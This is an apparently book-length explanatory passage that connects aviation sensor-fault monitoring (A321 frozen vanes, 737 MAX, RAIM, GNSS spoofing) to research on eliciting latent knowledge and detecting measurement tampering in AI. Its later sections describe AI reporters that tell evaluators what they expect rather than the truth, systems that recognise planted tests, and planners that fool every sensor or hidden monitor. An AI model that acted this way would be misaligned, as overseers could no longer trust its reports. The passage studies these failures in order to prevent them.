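Sensors 1 and 2 on the A321 froze at about 4.5 degrees eight minutes after take-off. The angle at which the protection activates gets smaller as the aircraft flies faster, and it eventually fell to 4.2 degrees. When the co-pilot switched off the autopilot, the computers lowered the nose in response to a danger that did not exist, and the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. About a minute after the autopilot went off, the computers rejected sensor 3.

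The crew also received a fault message about sensor 3. They switched off the unit that processed its readings, but this made no difference, so they switched it back on. Technicians on the ground then looked at all three values and suggested that sensors 1 and 2 might have frozen. When the crew switched off the unit for sensor 2, the computers turned off the protection, and the crew regained normal control and landed safely.

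### What a majority is worth

Voting works well if failures are independent. Suppose each sensor fails on its own in 1 flight in 10,000, and two sensors agree while the third differs. The probability that only the third sensor failed is about 1 in 10,000, and the probability that the other two both failed is about 1 in 100 million. The odds are therefore about 10,000 to 1 that the third sensor is the faulty one, and higher still because two broken sensors would also have to stick at similar angles to agree.

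If ice stops those two sensors together in 1 flight in 100,000, the odds fall to 10 to 1. If somebody knows that workers hosed the aircraft without covering the sensors, and that this freezes the same two in 1 flight in 100, the odds become 100 to 1 in favour of the sensor that disagrees. The three readings are the same in each case, but the right level of confidence depends on how the sensors might fail together, which the readings alone don't show.

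A working vane moves whenever the aircraft changes speed or attitude, so a constant angle is suspicious even if two sensors agree on it. The BFU received analyses in which airlines had searched their flight records for implausibly constant sensor values.

The weight estimates on Flight 888T gave another clue. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight partly from the angle of attack, while another subtracted the fuel burned from the take-off weight. The frozen sensors made these estimates differ, and the cockpit display showed "CHECK GW" (check gross weight), which the crew did not notice. The fuel calculation was a useful check because ice in a vane could not affect it.

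The Boeing 737 MAX had the opposite design error. It carried two angle-of-attack sensors, but its MCAS software, which lowered the nose when the angle seemed too high, used only one of them on each flight. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes the Indonesian investigators, who listed this reliance on one sensor among nine factors that contributed to the crash of October 2018. On that flight, a faulty sensor read about 21 degrees too high. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, bringing the total killed in the two crashes to 346. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* also attributes that loss of control to a false reading from a single sensor.

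Comparing the two sensors would have shown that they disagreed, but not which was wrong. For MCAS that is enough, because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. Boeing's revised software compares both sensors and keeps MCAS off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. A system that can't safely switch itself off, such as a car's steering on a motorway, needs a way to decide which sensor to trust.

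### A limit on errors nobody can see

A pilot landing in cloud can't compare the position a satellite receiver reports with the aircraft's true position. Aviation engineers therefore require the receiver to calculate a limit on its own error and warn the pilot if that limit is too large.

A satellite navigation receiver works out its position from its distances to several satellites. Four satellites are enough for it to find its position in three dimensions and its clock error. With a fifth, the receiver can check for faults, because if no position and clock error fit all five distances well, something is wrong. With six, it can also look for the faulty satellite by leaving out each one in turn. If only one satellite is faulty, the remaining five distances will normally fit a single position only when the receiver leaves out that satellite.

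This test is called *receiver autonomous integrity monitoring*, or RAIM. According to the *ARAIM milestone 2 report*, aviation has known of it since the late 1980s, but the original version supports only sideways guidance. An advanced version, ARAIM, may also guide aircraft vertically, where an undetected error is more dangerous. Its designers' target is an approach called LPV-200, as ARAIM TSG explains. This brings an aircraft down to 200 feet above the runway before the pilot has to see the ground. The main requirements are:

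| Requirement | Figure for LPV-200 |
|---|---|
| *Alert limit*: the largest error the approach can tolerate | 35 metres vertically, 40 metres horizontally |
| *Permitted risk*: the chance of a larger error without a timely warning | 2 in 10 million per approach |
| *Time to alert*: how soon a warning must come | 6 seconds |

The receiver calculates a *protection level*, a distance that its error should exceed with no more than the permitted probability. If the protection level is greater than the alert limit, the aircraft is not allowed to use the satellites for this approach.

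Inside GNSS's *Overview of Overbounding Techniques for Integrity Purposes* explains how the permitted risk determines a multiplier, K, for the standard deviation of the position error. Suppose half of the permitted risk, or 1 in 10 million, is allotted to vertical errors. If those errors follow a bell curve, K is 5.33. A standard deviation of 3 metres then gives a protection level of 16 metres, which is acceptable. A standard deviation of 7 metres gives a protection level of 37 metres, so the pilot may not use the guidance even if the position is exactly right.

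The receiver must also allow for a faulty satellite that the consistency test misses. It compares the position calculated from all satellites with the position calculated without one of them. Suppose it raises an alarm if the two heights differ by more than 12 metres, and the height without that satellite has a standard deviation of 4 metres. If that satellite is faulty but there is no alarm, the height from all satellites is within 12 metres of the height without it, which the fault hasn't affected.

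To find how much to add, the receiver needs the probability of a fault. If this is 1 in 100,000, and the designers allow this satellite 1 in 100 million of the risk, the extra margin may fail in 1 fault in 1,000. K is then 3.29 and the protection level is

12 + 3.29 × 4 = 25 metres

The fault probability has the same role as the anemometer program's 0.01 chance of a jam, and it must also come from outside the current readings. The *ARAIM milestone 2 report* notes that the probability may be higher for new groups of satellites and fall as they mature.

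Nobody could confirm that the risk is within the permitted limit just by watching landings. It would take 15 million approaches without a dangerous error to support this with 95% confidence, and conformal prediction would need about 5 million checked cases to give a finite interval at this level. The calculation relies on assumptions about rare errors, which can be badly wrong even when typical errors look as expected. If one position in 1,000 came from a bell curve three times as wide, the overall standard deviation would rise by only 0.4%, but errors beyond 5.33 standard deviations would be about 760 times as common as permitted. Engineers therefore use an *overbound*, a wider curve that also covers the rare errors.

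### False signals that agree

The consistency test detects errors that make the distances disagree. In *spoofing*, someone transmits false satellite signals that a receiver takes for real ones. If the false distances all fit one position 5 kilometres north of the aircraft, the receiver will compute that position, and the distances will agree as well as real ones do. The protection level may still be 16 metres. The test misses this deliberate error for the same reason that comparing three wind gauges misses a bias common to all of them.

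The arithmetic behind the protection level is sound, but the permitted risk covers only satellite failures and ordinary errors, not attempts to deceive the receiver. An attacker can also make the false signals agree with one another, so designers can't treat the errors as independent or estimate their frequency from satellite failure rates.

*Jamming*, which drowns out the signals, is easier to notice than spoofing because the receiver usually loses its position. Inside GNSS's *What Simple Measures Can Be Taken to Limit the Potential Impact* calls jamming and spoofing a significant concern of the last decade. OPSGROUP, an international organisation of flight crews and dispatchers, estimated that spoofing affected about 1,500 flights a day in August 2024, up from 300 in January. In June 2025 the International Air Transport Association reported that losses of satellite signal rose by 220% between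 2021 and 2024.

Websites map this interference within a day or two, using the positions that aircraft broadcast. One aircraft over an airport may look normal, but forty suddenly appearing there do not. A single crew can also detect the problem by comparing the satellite position with ground radio beacons or with an *inertial* system, which works out the aircraft's movement from its own accelerations. An inertial system needs no outside signals, but its errors grow with time. It is useful for detecting a sudden jump in the satellite position but poor at detecting a slow drift, especially if the flight computer has been correcting it with the false position.

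### From satellites to cameras

Camera systems could use a similar test. A picture of a runway's four corners gives eight coordinates, while the camera's position and orientation together have six unknowns. If the software knows the runway's dimensions, two equations are left over for checking.

In 2025 Romeo Valentin and others adapted RAIM to camera-based landing. Their neural network marks points on the runway and gives each an uncertainty. The system rejects the result if no aircraft position fits the points to within those uncertainties. The researchers reported that the network's uncertainties were well calibrated on their runway images.

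This is a sensible use of the method, and it should catch a neural network that misplaces one corner. But satellite signals come from separate spacecraft, whereas all the corners come from one image and one neural network, so glare or fog could shift several of them together. If the neural network mistakes a parallel runway of the same size for the right one, the corners will fit perfectly and the aircraft will line up with the wrong runway. The satellite position might reveal that mistake, unless it is wrong too.

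Designers of camera systems also lack a good figure for the probability of a fault. Satellite operators have monitored their signals for decades, but a neural network's failure rate can change with the weather, the airport or a software update. Taylor and colleagues allowed their detector to miss up to 20% of objects, while LPV-200 permits a dangerous error without warning in 0.00002% of approaches. The second limit is a million times lower, although the two figures count different things and a missed object is often harmless.

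### Planting known cases

When nobody can check the ordinary inputs, an engineer can add some for which the right answer is known. Airport security software, for example, places pictures of weapons in X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices. A wind service could replace some gauges' readings with zeros and count how often its program flags a possible jam.

A false case tests only the parts of the system it passes through. Zeros inserted by software test only the program, which could pass even if every real gauge had jammed. Blowing air of a known speed over an anemometer tests the gauge, the cable and the program together. In September 2010 a few members of the LIGO project, which searches for gravitational waves, secretly tested the whole search by moving the mirrors of its detectors to imitate a passing wave. Their colleagues found the signal, analysed it for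 months and drafted a paper before learning in March 2011 that it was a test.

In *Known Good, Known Bad*, Lavinda (2026) applied the idea to a chatbot instead of sensor data. In July 2026, Lavinda gave the free version of ChatGPT one correct set of results from a chemistry experiment and five versions that each had a planted error. ChatGPT caught three of the errors when asked only to evaluate the results, and the other two after Lavinda wrote that a teaching assistant had said something was wrong.

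In one case the chatbot recognised a mistake in the units but kept a conclusion that depended on it. It also raised speculative doubts about the correct results, which is why a test needs sound cases as well as faulty ones. Lavinda judged the answers while knowing which cases were faulty. The trial was also very small, so its detection rate of three out of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

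A monitor that catches all 100 faults planted in a larger test may still miss up to about 3% of faults of that kind. The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common faults are. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm for 95% of faulty gauges and 5% of sound ones. Its alarms are correct 95% of the time in a test where half the gauges are faulty, but only 16% of the time in service, where 1 gauge in 100 is faulty.

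Engineers can plant only the faults they think of. Someone testing the A320's monitoring might have frozen one sensor and watched the computers reject it, but never tried freezing two at the same angle. Planted cases may also differ from real ones in ways a system can detect, such as zeros that begin exactly on the hour. A system that learns to recognise planted cases can do well on all of them while its answers to ordinary cases remain unchecked.

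## Why might a system report what the sensors show and not what it believes?

Planted cases cover only questions whose answers somebody already knows. For other questions, it would help if people could ask the system what it believes and rely on the answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines how people might train a system to answer reliably about its beliefs, and why the obvious method could fail.

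*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses the example of a vault that holds a diamond and is full of machinery for stopping thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but can't operate the machinery, so an AI system does it. One part of the system, the *predictor*, takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. The system compares many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage a person would approve of. Many sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so the person can judge them only by the predicted footage.

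In some of the forecast pictures the diamond looks safe although it is gone, perhaps because a thief has left a replica or the camera is no longer showing the room. The system scores these sequences as highly as those that protect the diamond, because the pictures are the same. Yet the predictor could hardly forecast the picture correctly without taking account of what happened to the camera. Similarly, the anemometer program had to track the chance of a jam to forecast tomorrow's zero. Christiano and colleagues use the term *latent knowledge* for information that the predictor has but the picture doesn't show.

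A predictor does not always need to know what is really happening. If the picture will be the same whether or not a theft succeeds, the predictor can forecast it without working out which will happen. Christiano and colleagues therefore focus on cases where the forecast depends on the hidden fact.

### Two reporters

The obvious method is to add a *reporter*, an extra network component that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" People can train it on cases they can judge confidently, such as those where a much weaker AI system runs the machinery and any interference with the camera is easy to spot. They would then hope that the reporter also answers correctly in harder cases.

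Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in this training. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's own account of the situation into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator looks up the diamond's location and checks whether it is on the pedestal. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the forecast picture to work out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

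In the training cases the person is always right, so the translator and the human simulator give identical answers, and training on more cases like these would not separate them. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect replica, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, but the simulator answers that it is on the pedestal, which leaves the owner no better off than with the camera alone.

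The argument uses a test in which one researcher proposes a training method and another looks for any conceivable case, however unlikely, where it would produce the wrong reporter. A counterexample shows that the method isn't guaranteed to work, but it doesn't mean the method would usually fail.

### Truthful and honest answers

Friedl and colleagues turned this problem into mathematics in 2026. Let Y be the variable that a question asks about, and let o be everything the system observes when it answers. The answer y is *truthful* if Y really has the value y. It is *honest* if the system's own model of the world makes no other value more probable:

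P_A(Y = y | o) ≥ P_A(Y = y′ | o) for every possible value y′

Here P_A is the probability according to the system's model. An *evaluation simulator* gives the answer that its evaluator would judge correct. The evaluator can be a person or an automatic check, so the human simulator is one kind of evaluation simulator.

The jammed anemometer shows how the three kinds of answer differ. Suppose the weather reporter has seen three zeros in a row and, using the same assumptions as the earlier program, is 18% confident that the air is calm. Its evaluator sees the same gauge but assumes it works.

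| What has happened | Probability | Truthful answer | Honest answer | Simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge works, air is calm | 9% | calm | windy | calm |
| Gauge has jammed, air is calm | 9% | calm | windy | calm |
| Gauge has jammed, air is windy | 82% | windy | windy | calm |

The honest answer is false in the first two rows, where the simulator happens to be right. Answering honestly is still the better policy here, because it gives a true answer 82% of the time.

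An honest answer in this sense also leaves out the system's confidence. After one zero the program is 92% confident of calm, and after two it is 55% confident, but its honest answer is "calm" both times. A crane crew that needs 90% confidence could not tell from the answer which day meets that threshold. Friedl and colleagues chose this definition because language models mostly assert things instead of listing probabilities, and they say a question about confidence would need a different definition.

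Proper scoring rules reward a system for reporting the probability it assigns, but someone has to know the outcome to apply them. The owner of the diamond wants honest answers to questions that nobody will ever score, so the honesty a system learns on scored questions has to carry over to these.

### When honest systems are truthful

Friedl and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently capable and well-informed systems, the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones. Being "well-informed" is a strict condition, because the system's observations must always leave only one possible value for the variable. Requiring that the most probable value always be the true one sounds weaker but is mathematically equivalent.

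The proof uses Richens and Everitt's theorem to show that a system that is "capable" in their sense has a nearly correct causal model. The new theorem therefore has the same restrictions as theirs.

The proof starts with a perfect model, which gives the true value a probability of 1 if the observations determine it. A capable system's model is slightly wrong, but its errors shrink as its decisions approach the best possible. Once the errors are small enough that the true value has a probability above one half, no other value can be more probable, so the system's best guess is true.

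Friedl and colleagues illustrate the conditions with football referees. One referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time and repeats one of their wrong calls. He is honest but not truthful, and greater ability would not have helped. Another has perfect linesmen but believes they took bribes, so he ignores their correct report. He is honest too, but his false answer comes from a bad model of the situation.

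Most beliefs based on sensors resemble the first referee's. If there is any chance that a gauge has jammed and nothing else settles the matter, the theorem does not apply. A simpler argument applies more widely. A system rewarded for each true answer maximizes its expected reward by giving its best guess, even when that guess may be wrong. Rewarding truth therefore encourages honesty if the evaluator knows the truth.

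### When the evaluator makes mistakes

Some mistakes are harmless. Suppose an evaluator knows the weather but presses the wrong button on one answer in twenty, at random. The system can't predict these slips, so it should still expect the true verdict on each question, and it does best by answering honestly.

An evaluator's mistake is *learnable* if, given what the system observes, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. Suppose the evaluator grades every answer by the anemometer's reading. After one or two readings of zero, the system should expect the evaluator to say "calm", and calm is also the most probable weather. After the third zero, the evaluator will still say "calm", but the weather is probably windy. The mistake becomes learnable at this point, and the system has to choose between reward and honesty.

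Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every "robustly capable" system, meaning one that earns the highest expected reward available in the training conditions, is an evaluation simulator. The reward is for matching the evaluator, so when the evaluator gets a question predictably wrong, a system earns the most by giving the same wrong answer. The network that scored 100% by copying labels from jammed gauges did this.

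The theorem depends on the system getting the highest possible reward, which real training may not achieve. Suppose 5 of 10,000 labels are predictably wrong. A direct translator would match 99.95% of the labels and a simulator would match 100%. If the translator were much easier to learn, or if the training method penalized simulators by more than this difference, training could still produce the translator.

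Christiano and colleagues are fairly optimistic about errors in the training labels. They estimate that if a network can learn honest reporting from 10,000 examples, it can tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. They also suggest penalizing only answers that a person is sure are wrong, and rechecking the few labels that have an unusually large influence on what the network learns. But these measures help only if something already favours honest reporting when the labels are perfect.

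### Perfect feedback in training

The last theorem concerns perfect labels. Suppose the weather service trains its reporter while every gauge works, so the evaluator's verdicts are always right. An honest reporter and an evaluation simulator would earn the same reward throughout training. If the wind gauge later jams, the honest reporter answers "windy" while the simulator answers "calm".

Friedl and colleagues call a training strategy *indifferent* between two systems if its developers cannot rule out that it will produce either one. They prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other conditions, a strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable systems may produce an evaluation simulator. The proof compares an honest system, which aims to give the answer most likely to be true, with one that aims to match the evaluator. Both behave the same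 way in training, so they are equally capable there. In the new conditions, the system that matches the evaluator remains capable but pursues the wrong goal, which researchers call *goal misgeneralization*.

If we grant indifference, it follows easily that developers can't rule out the dishonest system. The theorem is still useful because it shows that a solution must give developers a reason besides the training score to expect the honest system.

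The paper's abstract states the result more broadly, as a limit on every feedback-based strategy that depends only on the system's behaviour. But such a strategy isn't necessarily indifferent. Networks usually learn by *gradient descent*, which adjusts their internal numbers in small steps to reduce error and may reach some solutions more easily than others. If developers knew that it reached direct translators more easily, their strategy would not be indifferent, even though they only scored answers.

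The proof doesn't show that a simulator is likely, and there are plausible reasons to expect either result. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so looking up the answer may be the easiest thing for a reporter to learn. But people also appear in the predictor's data, so it may already contain a good model of what they would conclude, and the reporter could use that instead. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that examine a system's internal states, since these can distinguish between systems that behave alike.

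### More sensors

One remedy is to make the hidden fact observable. Astronomers had only inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. Similarly, the vault's owner could add cameras, scales and microphones, then reward the reporter for correct answers in cases that used to be too hard to judge.

Extra sensors worked well against ice and broken wiring, but the vault has a search process that compares plans by the camera images they would produce. Suppose it compares 100 billion plans, of which ten protect the diamond. Three cameras watch the room, and each would wrongly show a safe diamond under one plan in 1,000. If these errors are independent, all three cameras are wrong under one plan in a billion, or 100 plans. The search then finds 110 plans for which every camera would show a safe diamond, and the diamond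 is gone in 100 of them.

A good replica looks right on every camera at once, so the cameras' errors are not independent. If they were, adding a fourth camera would reduce the expected number of misleading plans from 100 to 0.1. A scale would help more than another camera, but only until some plan produces a replica of the right weight.

Christiano and colleagues approve of installing many independent sensors but don't want to depend on them. A sufficiently capable planner might still find plans that fool every sensor, and they think it would be dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it. Adding sensors also doesn't rule out the human simulator, which can predict all the readings and report what a person would conclude from them.

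### Hidden sensors

The owner could instead install a sensor in secret and never use it in training or planning. If the system chooses plans only by how the ordinary camera's picture will look, it gains nothing by misleading the hidden sensor. If the camera and the hidden sensor disagreed, that would be good evidence that something is wrong, much as it was on Flight 888T when the fuel calculation disagreed with the frozen vanes.

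This check can fail by accident because a replica or an obstruction that misleads one camera may also mislead the other. A capable system might also work out from the owner's past behaviour that another sensor exists. And the check loses value each time the designers use it to choose between systems. Suppose half of their designs protect the diamond, and one in ten of the others would mislead the hidden sensor too. A design that passes then has a 91% chance of protecting the diamond. But if a long run of failures suggests that only 1 design in 100 protects it, a design that passes has only a 9% chance. The designers should therefore investigate why a system failed before they try another one.

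### Sensors that don't exist

Another proposal is to ask the system about sensors that nobody has installed. Engineers would move a camera to many random positions, record its pictures, and train the system to predict each picture from a description of the camera's position. They could then ask what a camera behind the pedestal would show, or search for an imaginary sensor whose reading would change a person's mind about the diamond.

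A system that knows there is no camera behind the pedestal could predict what a camera there would have shown. It could also predict what the data file will contain after someone has entered a description of the nonexistent camera. The file might contain an error message or a blank picture. Both habits fit the training examples, because every example comes from a sensor that really was there.

Engineers could add examples that reward the system for reporting what it believes, but the question they ask it may be unclear. A plan that interferes with every camera in the room would also have affected a camera behind the pedestal, so a correct prediction of that camera's picture would be misleading. The owner wanted to know what an unaffected camera would have shown. In some situations, there may be no sensor people can describe that would reveal the difference between what the existing sensors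 show and what happened.

### Sensors that are harder to mislead

The owner could also try to make false readings harder to produce than the result they are supposed to show. For example, the diamond could carry a tag that keeps proving it holds a secret code without revealing the code. Anyone imitating the signal would need the code, so a false picture of the room would no longer be enough.

A cryptographic tag on the diamond would be strong protection for an ordinary vault, and cryptographers have long experience with such proofs. Its weak point is that the signal proves only that the tag is working and within reach, so the owner has to infer that the diamond is still attached. A device that destroys the code when someone removes the tag would need its own sensor to detect the removal. The valve light at Three Mile Island had the same kind of gap between what it indicated and what people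 needed to know. Most things that sensors measure, such as the wind or a patient's health, can't carry a tag at all.

### Better-informed people

The owner could improve the labels instead of the sensors. Christiano and colleagues consider asking one person to operate the vault and try to mislead another who is watching. The operator knows what happened and can label the case correctly even when the watcher would get it wrong. A reporter that imitates the watcher would then score worse on those cases.

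A reporter could instead imitate someone with ordinary human knowledge who thinks of every possibility. Suppose a person could find 100 weaknesses in the system, and the operator uses one that the watcher never considers. A reporter that checks all 100 would label the case correctly. It would still miss interference that depends on physics no person understands, even though the predictor had taken it into account.

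People could use AI assistants to learn more physics, which would raise the standard a simulator has to meet. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this is always a practical way to close the gap. For example, training can produce a network that makes excellent predictions about proteins without producing an explanation a biologist could learn, and finding that explanation might take far more computing than the training did.

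A more radical idea is to search for the change to people's own model of the world that would best let them predict what the camera shows. This might give them all the predictor's knowledge, but the best model for prediction may have no variable that corresponds to "diamond". People who adopted it could predict the camera image and still not know how to tell whether the diamond is there.

### Different concepts

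Friedl and colleagues set this difficulty aside by assuming that the system's model and the real environment contain the same variables, and that each question clearly refers to one of them. They acknowledge that it may be hard even to define an honest answer when the question is about something with no counterpart in the system's model.

Christiano and colleagues give the example of people who believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, and who put questions to a system that knows about viruses. Suppose ten guests fall ill after a party. If they caught an infection, Christiano and colleagues think the system should say that miasma was present, because something real is producing the pattern that these people use the word to explain. If someone poisoned the guests, it should say that miasma was not present. This translation seems sensible, though its boundaries are vague, and Christiano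 and colleagues would not count a failure on such a question against a training method.

Ordinary questions about the vault are clearer. A predictor might represent the room as constantly changing fields, with no lasting objects. Even so, if someone has swapped the diamond for a replica, the claim that yesterday's diamond is still on the pedestal is plainly false. As with the distance to the car ahead, a concept can have unclear boundaries even when the dangerous mistakes are obvious. It is therefore reasonable to assume shared variables when defining the goal for such questions, but a training method still has to find the translation.

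### Penalizing the simulator

How the two reporters reach their answers might distinguish them if the answers themselves don't. Christiano and colleagues examine several penalties that training could add to a reporter's score.

A penalty on complexity should favour the translator as long as its dictionary is simpler than the simulator's model of human reasoning. But the dictionary may grow with the predictor. If the model of human reasoning takes a million numbers, and the dictionary takes one number for every hundred variables in the predictor, the translator is simpler only while the predictor has fewer than 100 million variables.

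A penalty on computing time has a similar but less serious problem. The translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made, while the simulator has to repeat the person's reasoning from the picture. If the training questions required difficult enough reasoning, this might give the translator a lasting advantage. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that someone will find such questions.

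Training could also penalize reporters that rely on late results in the predictor's calculations, because the predictor has to calculate what happens to the diamond before it can calculate the final picture. This can fail if a thief first makes sure that the owner will never notice anything, and only then decides whether to steal. The predictor can then establish that the owner will believe the diamond is safe before it can establish whether it is, so a reporter trained to avoid late results could answer "safe" based on what the owner will believe.

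Training could also penalize reporters that would work with many different predictors. A simulator needs only the picture, so it works with any predictor that produces one, whereas a translator's dictionary fits a single predictor. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by checking that it is attached to the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers otherwise. If the predictor is simple to describe, this check adds little complexity.

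The most interesting penalty is for odd patterns in the reports across many cases. Suppose the machinery stops a thief in 1% of cases, and the camera gives a false picture of safety in another 1%. When the plan has a certain harmless-looking feature, the chance of a false picture rises to 49%. The predictor has learned this, but people haven't. Among plans with this feature, the diamond looks safe about half the time, and a person who sees it looking safe will think it equally likely that the machinery worked and that the picture is false. The simulator therefore reports each of these events in about 25% of cases but hardly ever both together, although unrelated events this frequent should coincide in about 6% of cases. The translator reports them in 1% and 49% of cases, and both together in about 0.5%, as one would expect of unrelated events.

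A person could notice the simulator's strange pattern without knowing what the feature does. The counterexample is a reporter that predicts such checks and adjusts its answers to pass them. This takes extra computation, but the amount may depend mainly on how people reason, so with a large enough predictor, this reporter could still need less computation than the translator. Christiano and colleagues call their argument far from conclusive, and think that some consistency check may give the translator a clear advantage.

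In 2021 Christiano put the chance that some method can solve the problem in the worst case at perhaps 50%. The theorems of 2026 leave that question open, because they apply to strategies that favor neither reporter. Each of these penalties is an attempt to design a strategy that does favor one.

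## Can a system's belief be read out when people cannot check the facts?

Researchers have since built computer versions of the thought experiment about the vault and its diamond. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) represented the vault as a list in a short Python program, with a diamond in it at the start. A "protector" and a "robber" each run a few lines of code, and three checks then test for properties that a diamond should have, such as hardness. A language model learns to predict the results of these checks from the program's text. Roger and colleagues wanted to know whether the model's internal calculations could also reveal if the diamond was really there, although nobody had given it the true answer for any difficult program.

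### A benchmark with hidden answers

The benchmark has a *trusted set* of simple programs, for which the checks are always right, and an *untrusted set*, for which the checks can be wrong. A program is a *real positive* if all three checks show a diamond and it is there, and a *fake positive* if all three show a diamond but it is gone. Each version of the diamond dataset has 5,000 trusted programs for training and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 40% are real positives and 10% are fake. A detection method may use the results of all the checks, but not the true answers for untrusted programs. Roger and colleagues used those answers only to score the methods and to train comparison models, whose performance served as a ceiling.

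They scored each method by its *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen real positive a higher number than a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

The most successful method looked for disagreement. Interference that misleads only some of the checks leaves them contradicting one another. Roger and colleagues fitted a linear probe to separate untrusted programs with contradictory checks from trusted programs, then applied it to programs whose checks all showed a diamond. It reached an AUROC of 0.93. Another probe learned to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that fake positives would look stranger to the model than real ones, and reached 0.91. The other three datasets were harder:

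| Dataset | What a method has to judge | How well the model predicted single checks (AUROC) | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether the diamond is still there | 0.97 | 0.93, well above simple baselines |
| Generated stories | Whether a fictional AI system meets a profit target | 0.92 | Above the baselines, far below a nearly perfect ceiling |
| Text properties | Whether a passage meets a stated condition | 0.84 | Above the baselines, well below the ceiling |
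| Function correctness | Whether a program that passes its tests is correct | 0.77 | No better than the baselines |

Roger and colleagues contradict themselves about the diamond programs, writing in one place that no method came close to the ceiling and in another that four did. It is clearer that, across the datasets, the methods worked best where the model predicted the checks best, which is what we would expect if they depend on what the model has worked out. On the stories, some probes fitted only to trusted cases scored well below 0.5, which means they tended to rank fake positives above real ones.

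As in the original thought experiment, the trusted labels fit both "the diamond is there" and "all the checks show a diamond". Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) address this kind of ambiguity by learning several concepts that all fit the labelled examples but differ on new ones (*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*). This makes the alternatives visible, but somebody still has to decide which concept corresponds to the diamond being there.

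### What the diamond probes detected

The experimenters knew where the diamond was because they could run each program, but they had less evidence about what the model believed. A probe trained on the true answers shows that the model contains information about the diamond, but as with the probes in the first section, that doesn't make the information a belief.

The scoring also doesn't show what the successful probes detected. Roger and colleagues excluded programs in which the diamond was safe but at least one check would have shown a diamond whether or not it was there. They did this because a detector of interference is as useful as a detector of diamonds for discouraging interference. A probe could therefore score well by detecting interference, without detecting the diamond at all. The difference matters for a wind gauge, because someone who knows only that it has jammed still doesn't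 know whether today is calm. In another test, the scores hardly changed when they replaced the programming keywords with arbitrary letters, which suggests that the model relied more on patterns in the dataset than on its knowledge of Python.

Roger and colleagues acknowledge that none of the methods gives a calibrated probability. AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks the examples, so a probe that gave every real positive 0.51 and every fake one 0.50 would score a perfect 1.

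They did find a way to choose a threshold without true answers. They fitted two overlapping bell curves to the scores of all the positives, treated the lower curve as the fakes, and set a threshold that should let 5% of the fakes through. The two best probes let through 3.8% and 3.5%, which is a good result, but the threshold also rejects real positives. The first probe had an AUROC of 0.93, which would mean it rejected about 38% of the real positives if the two groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width.

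The fitted curves could also provide a probability, if the analyst knows how common fakes are. The diamond programs used for training have four real positives for every fake, so a score equally typical of both would mean an 80% probability that the diamond is there. The text properties data have ten real positives for every fake, so the same kind of score would mean 91%. The AUROC would be the same at either ratio. Roger and colleagues expect this curve-fitting to be harder on real data, where the scores may form more than two clusters.

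### Truth without labels

A year before the benchmark, Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to find truth inside language models without using any true answers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), they turned each question into two statements, one answering yes and the other no, and fitted a probe to the model's activations for both. If p₊ is the probe's output for the "yes" statement and p₋ its output for the "no" statement, the penalty is

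(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The squared difference is zero when the outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its denial should. The other term stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for every statement. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. It also stayed accurate when the prompt led a model to answer wrongly.

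Burns and colleagues judged the probe by whether its answers were true. They would have scored it as wrong if it correctly reported a false belief held by the model.

The penalty also works badly for uncertain beliefs. After three zeros in a row, the anemometer program is 18% confident that the air is calm and 82% confident that it isn't. A probe that reported these figures would incur a penalty of 0.18², or about 0.03, while one that reported the gauge's reading, with 1 for "calm" and 0 for "not calm", would incur none. The probe that repeats the jammed gauge therefore scores better than the one that reports the program's actual belief.

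*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), by Levinstein and Herrmann, raised the general form of this objection, that coherence alone can't single out truth. Probes trained on true and false labels avoid this problem, but the ones Levinstein and Herrmann re-examined failed on negated sentences.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues made it easier to establish what a model knows by fine-tuning models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question, and to answer correctly otherwise. A model's correct answers without the name gave some reason to think it still had the knowledge when it answered the same kind of question wrongly. The best probe recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between the two conditions, and 75% on questions harder than those used to fit it. For example, if the model's answers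 scored 0.90 without the name and 0.40 with it, recovering 89% would bring the score to about 0.85. But AUROC measures only how well scores rank true answers above false ones. Knowledge may also be easier to recover from a model fine-tuned to err when a name appears than from one trained throughout to copy an evaluator's mistakes.

More recent work gives less reason to trust such probes. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat an earlier study in which a probe reached an AUROC of 0.96 on transcripts of a model lying in a role-play. With similar settings but a different model, Claude Haiku 3.5, they got 0.70. Using only the last token of each response raised this to 0.82. The method may need adjusting for each model, which is hard without labelled lies from the situation of interest.

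### Asking another model

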